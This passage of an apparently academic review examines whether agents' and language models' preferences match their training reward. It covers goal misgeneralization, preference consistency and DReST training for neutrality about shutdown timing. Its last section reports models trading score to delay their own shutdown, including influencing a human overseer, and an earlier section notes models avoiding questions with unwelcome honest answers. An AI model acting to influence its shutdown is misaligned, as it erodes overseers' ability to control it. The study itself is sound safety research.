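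This supports generalization, since a narrow range of comparisons settled many others. But the range an agent needs seems to depend on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and these agents still went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Enlarging the region where the cheese could appear helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

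Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare comparisons may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of training levels distinguishes the true goal from a proxy, such as reaching the corner. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops within ε of the best possible return and α is no larger than ε, this policy could be the result. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. In CoinRun, including 2% of levels that distinguish the goals was enough to make it much less common.

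They propose training for minimax regret instead. The regret on a level is the best possible return minus the return the policy earns. An adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent learns to do better on them. Because a policy can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum therefore loses at most ε on any mix of levels, however rare those levels were at first. In experiments, current methods of this kind misgeneralized less often than ordinary training, though they still sometimes failed.

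The guarantee of matching the reward covers only the best option on each level. It also requires that the adversary can generate the levels that matter and that the reward is right in them. To cover the lower ranks, some levels would have to leave out the better options, as the consistency theorems require.

### Objects that never earned a reward

Some tests offer a choice between options that training never compared. In another of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding episodes in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 episodes. It fairly reliably preferred the gem, although it had never been rewarded for reaching either object.

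Brown and Young (2026) ran a much larger test in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes that contained no other object. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the rest had a second stage of training, usually with a different goal. The researchers then offered each agent all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. In at least 231 of these pairs, neither object had ever earned the agent a reward.

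To check whether the choices fitted a single ranking, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing one object over another depends on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. For 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, compared with 50% for guessing. Nothing in training required the choices to fit a single ranking.

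This result is evidence that the agent's preferences are close to complete and consistent. It isn't a strict test of completeness, because a pair in which the agent reached one object 55 times and the other 45 times counts the same as a pair split 100 to 0. But the reward can't be the source of the ranking, since it was zero for most of these objects.

Brown and Young propose that the ranking comes from similarity to the training goal. In the simplest version of their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its color and its shape, and features that the network picks up easily gain value faster. Let *s* and *c* be the speeds for shape and color. If all values start at zero and training raises the red cross to a value of 1, an object that shares only its shape gets

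$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+c^2}$$

and one that shares only its color gets *c*²/(*s*² + *c*²). If shape is twice as fast as color, a blue cross has a value of 0.8 and a red ring 0.2. The agent then ranks the red cross first, followed by the blue cross, the red ring and the blue ring, even though training only ever rewarded it for reaching the red cross.

The full model also lets training on one feature affect the value of another. It has 57 fitted parameters shared across 298 agents, including some that trained with a distractor object in the maze. When the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still worked well at predicting the choices of agents with two stages. Goals from the first stage kept some of their value after the second, so two agents with the same final reward could rank objects differently.

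Shape mattered more than color for these agents, but the agent with the yellow line had followed color. The details of such rankings may therefore depend on the network and the images. Brown and Young tested only one network design and one learning algorithm, and trained each agent once.

### Stated preferences of language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also tested language models on choices between outcomes that probably never appeared together in training. The researchers described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers.

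Larger models answered more decisively and more consistently across versions of a question. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles. If the direction of every preference were random, a quarter of all triples of options would form cycles, but for the largest models the probability of a cycle was below 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, and add that decisive preferences could still be randomly arranged. The low rate of cycles makes that unlikely. But the format can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, since a model's answers may vary in either case. The improvement test could distinguish them, but fitting a utility to each outcome can't, because the fit already assumes that all the outcomes lie on one scale.

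Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and with outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and never less than 88.9%.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether the remaining inconsistencies are just noise around one ranking. It uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses X over Y at least half the time, and Y over Z at least half the time, it should choose X over Z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The violations were larger than noise around a single ranking could explain, and they persisted when the researchers kept the prompt and the order of the options fixed. In one model's choices about the Moral Machine, a set of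 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, whole blocks of items departed from the overall ranking.

A model can have cyclic preferences even if it follows a transitive ranking each time it answers. Suppose it uses the rankings B, C, D; C, D, B; and D, B, C equally often. It then chooses B over C, C over D, and D over B, each two times out of three. Cyclic preferences are compatible with the high accuracy of a single ranking, because the few choices that the ranking gets wrong may still follow a pattern.

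These studies provide evidence about whether the models' preferences are complete and consistent, but not about whether they match the reward, because none compares the models' choices with the scores that a training reward would give. Stated preferences may also have little effect on other behavior. Zhou and Ackerman offered models outcomes they preferred as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. The preferences might be shallow, but the models might also have been doing their best already or not have believed the offer.

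### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the choices more consequential by requiring models to carry out the tasks they chose. They tested 20 models from ten providers in three experiments. Models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, between two questions to answer, and between two professional tasks from different sectors of the economy. In the last experiment, the researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens, but the models didn't know they would.

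The models shared many preferences. Their median rank correlation was 0.79 for categories of question and 0.53 for economic sectors. They liked explaining concepts and troubleshooting, and avoided ethical judgments and product recommendations. Nearly all of them liked one artificial category best: questions based on what models write when they can write about anything. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome. The estimated effect was equivalent to choosing such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven.

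Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors, even for answers of the same length. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. Developers want models to do tedious work, and a reward for being helpful gives no obvious reason to avoid real estate. This is suggestive, but the researchers had no access to the rewards, so they couldn't directly test whether the preferences match them. They also acknowledge that they can't tell which stage of training produced a preference without versions of the models from before the later stages.

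It is also unclear which ranking the preferences should match. Developers commonly fit a reward model to pairs of answers to the same question. Adding 5 points to the score of every answer to one question wouldn't change any of those comparisons, so the data doesn't determine how an answer to one question should rank against an answer to another. In the experiment, however, the model chooses a question and answers it in a single response to a single prompt. A developer could therefore test the inheritance claim directly by having its reward model score both possible responses and comparing the scores with the model's choice.

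The study's evidence on completeness and consistency is clearer. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles among questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. But the position of the options strongly affected some models' choices. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, favored whichever professional task came first by odds of 257 to 1, other things being equal. When the researchers excluded models with strong position biases, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance with 13 models.

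### Portfolios and labels

Position matters even more when the options are equally good. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios with stated expected returns and standard deviations. They required one-token answers and, where possible, read the label probabilities directly from the network. For most tests, they showed each pair in both orders and averaged out the effect of position.

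The table shows some of their results. A score of 1 is perfect on every measure. For identical portfolios, a model scores 1 if it chooses each label equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The last column measures whether the odds between two portfolios stay the same when a third, clearly worse one is added to the menu.

| Model | Takes the better portfolio | Transitivity | Identical portfolios | Worse third option |
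|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |

All 12 models favored a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both counts. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models nearly always chose the same label. If we applied the behavioral definition of preference to choices made in one fixed order, we would conclude that these models prefer a portfolio to itself. A reliable choice is evidence of a preference between options only if the model still picks the same option when the labels and positions change.

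Buchanan and Foster also report a score for completeness, which they define as the probability that the model answers with one of the offered labels. A model with a preferential gap could score 1, so the score doesn't measure completeness in the sense that matters for shutdown. The transitivity results are relevant to whether a single ranking fits the choices.

Every model was averse to risk. To measure how averse, the researchers gave each portfolio a value of

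$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, and a higher β means more aversion. Consider a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 10% and 30%. The formula favors the riskier one if β is below about 0.0057. The estimates ranged from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B, so the formula predicts opposite choices for these two models.

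This comparison doesn't show whether a training reward favored caution, so the risk attitudes aren't evidence about matching. A further experiment by Buchanan and Foster provides limited evidence. They fine-tuned an open model toward chosen values of β, and its choices then closely matched those targets. But this training directly addressed the tradeoff between risk and return.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* that this kind of training can carry over to new subjects. They taught small models to act on their own probability estimates and the costs stated in the prompt. For example, if needless support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, a model should intervene whenever it thinks the probability of dropping out is above 9.1%. Training made the models much more coherent, often even in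 subjects and wordings it hadn't covered. Each prompt states how much the outcomes matter, so the study is about applying a given ranking and doesn't bear on either part of the inheritance claim.

### A reward that pays less for repetition

The agents discussed so far acquired their preferences as a by-product of training. Thornley and his colleagues instead designed a reward to make agents choose randomly between trajectory lengths, as his proposal requires, while still choosing well among trajectories of the same length.

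Their reward is called DReST, for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same maze many times in a row, in what they call mini-episodes. In mini-episode *i*, a coin of value *c* earns

$$\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

Here *n* is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose the same trajectory length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the largest total coin value available at the chosen length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1.

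Dividing by *m* removes the advantage of the length that offers more coins. If the best short trajectory collects a coin worth 2 and the best long one collects a coin worth 4, both earn 1 before the λ factor applies. Taking a worse coin at either length still earns less. The λ factor reduces the reward for a length that the agent has chosen more often than its share and raises it for one chosen less often.

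An example with two mini-episodes, two lengths and a λ of 0.9 shows why this favors random choice. The agent always takes the best coins for its chosen length, so it earns 1 in the first mini-episode. In the second, it earns 0.9^(1/2), or 0.949, if it repeats the length, and 0.9^(−1/2), or 1.054, if it switches. An agent that chooses the long trajectory with probability *p* each time switches with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.949 in total, and one that chooses evenly at random earns 2.001 on average. Over 32 mini-episodes, the first earns 15.9 and the second averages 32.7.

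Alternating between the lengths would earn even more, 2.054 over two mini-episodes. Training prevents this by making the mini-episodes look identical to the agent. The agent can't tell what it chose before, so the best it can do is choose randomly.

Under DReST, a trajectory has no fixed return, because its reward depends on earlier choices. Each series of mini-episodes has a total reward, so every pair of series is ranked. But within a mini-episode, the best policy doesn't reliably choose one trajectory length over another. A complete ranking of series can therefore produce an agent with gaps in its preferences among single trajectories.

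### Does the gap appear in new situations?

Thornley and his colleagues first tested DReST in 2025 on simple agents that store their policy in a table, so they couldn't test whether the behavior carries over to new mazes. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks and tested them on mazes they hadn't seen. The entropy of the choice between lengths was 0.747 with one learning algorithm and 0.769 with the other, compared with about 0 for agents trained on the ordinary coin reward. If the agents divided their choices the same way in every maze, an entropy of 0.75 would correspond to choosing one length about 79% of the time and the other 21%.

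In the new mazes, the DReST agents also collected 11% and 18% more of the available coin value than the ordinary agents, so choosing randomly between lengths did not reduce the coins they collected there, given the length chosen. The ordinary agents did better on the training mazes.

The latest version of the paper also reports results for two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training prompt offers two short trajectories and two long ones, with one better and one worse option of each length. Before training, Qwen chose a long trajectory with an average probability of 99.5% and Llama with 78.9%. After training, these averages were 48.7% and 50.2% on kinds of tasks that weren't in the training data, and both models almost never chose the worse option of either length.

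These results bear on completeness because they show that training on a reward can leave an agent without a reliable choice between lengths. They also bear on matching because the models took the option with the higher reward at each length. To confirm a gap in the strict sense, we would also want to test the worse short option alone against the better long one. The four-option prompts never isolate this pair, so they don't show whether a model that always avoids the worse short option would choose it half the time if the better short option were removed.

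### Paying to influence shutdown

Cullen and colleagues' hardest test uses a kind of choice that DReST training never included. In training, each option led to one trajectory with certainty. In the test, chance determines when shutdown happens, and the model can make a late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score for each trajectory length. Doing so raises its expected score.

For example, suppose an early shutdown is worth 4 points and a late one 10, and each is equally likely. The expected score is 7. By giving up 1 point in either case, the model can raise the probability of a late shutdown to 90%. The scores are then 3 and 9, and the expected score is 8.4. An agent that maximizes expected score would make this trade. An agent that is neutral about length wouldn't, because it would score 1 point less whether shutdown came early or late.

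The researchers gave each model 500 such prompts and read the probability of each option from the network.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of prompts where influencing is more likely than not | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

An earlier version of the experiment used a smaller Llama model and described the target of the influence as a human overseer. In that version, DReST training reduced the rate from 91% to 47%.

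So the training carried over to a new kind of choice, though far from perfectly. A neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, but the trained models still did so with a probability of 20% to 30%. The researchers also checked whether the models had simply learned to avoid influencing shutdown. When influencing it improved the score for each length, Qwen favored doing so, as a neutral agent should. Llama remained reluctant, so its lower probability in the main test probably reflects in part a general aversion to influencing shutdown.

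The result also depends on how an operator runs the model. If the operator always took the more probable option, both models would almost never give something up to influence shutdown. But the same rule would stop them from choosing randomly between trajectory lengths. A model that gives the long trajectory a probability of 48.7% on some prompt would choose the short one every time, and so prefer it.
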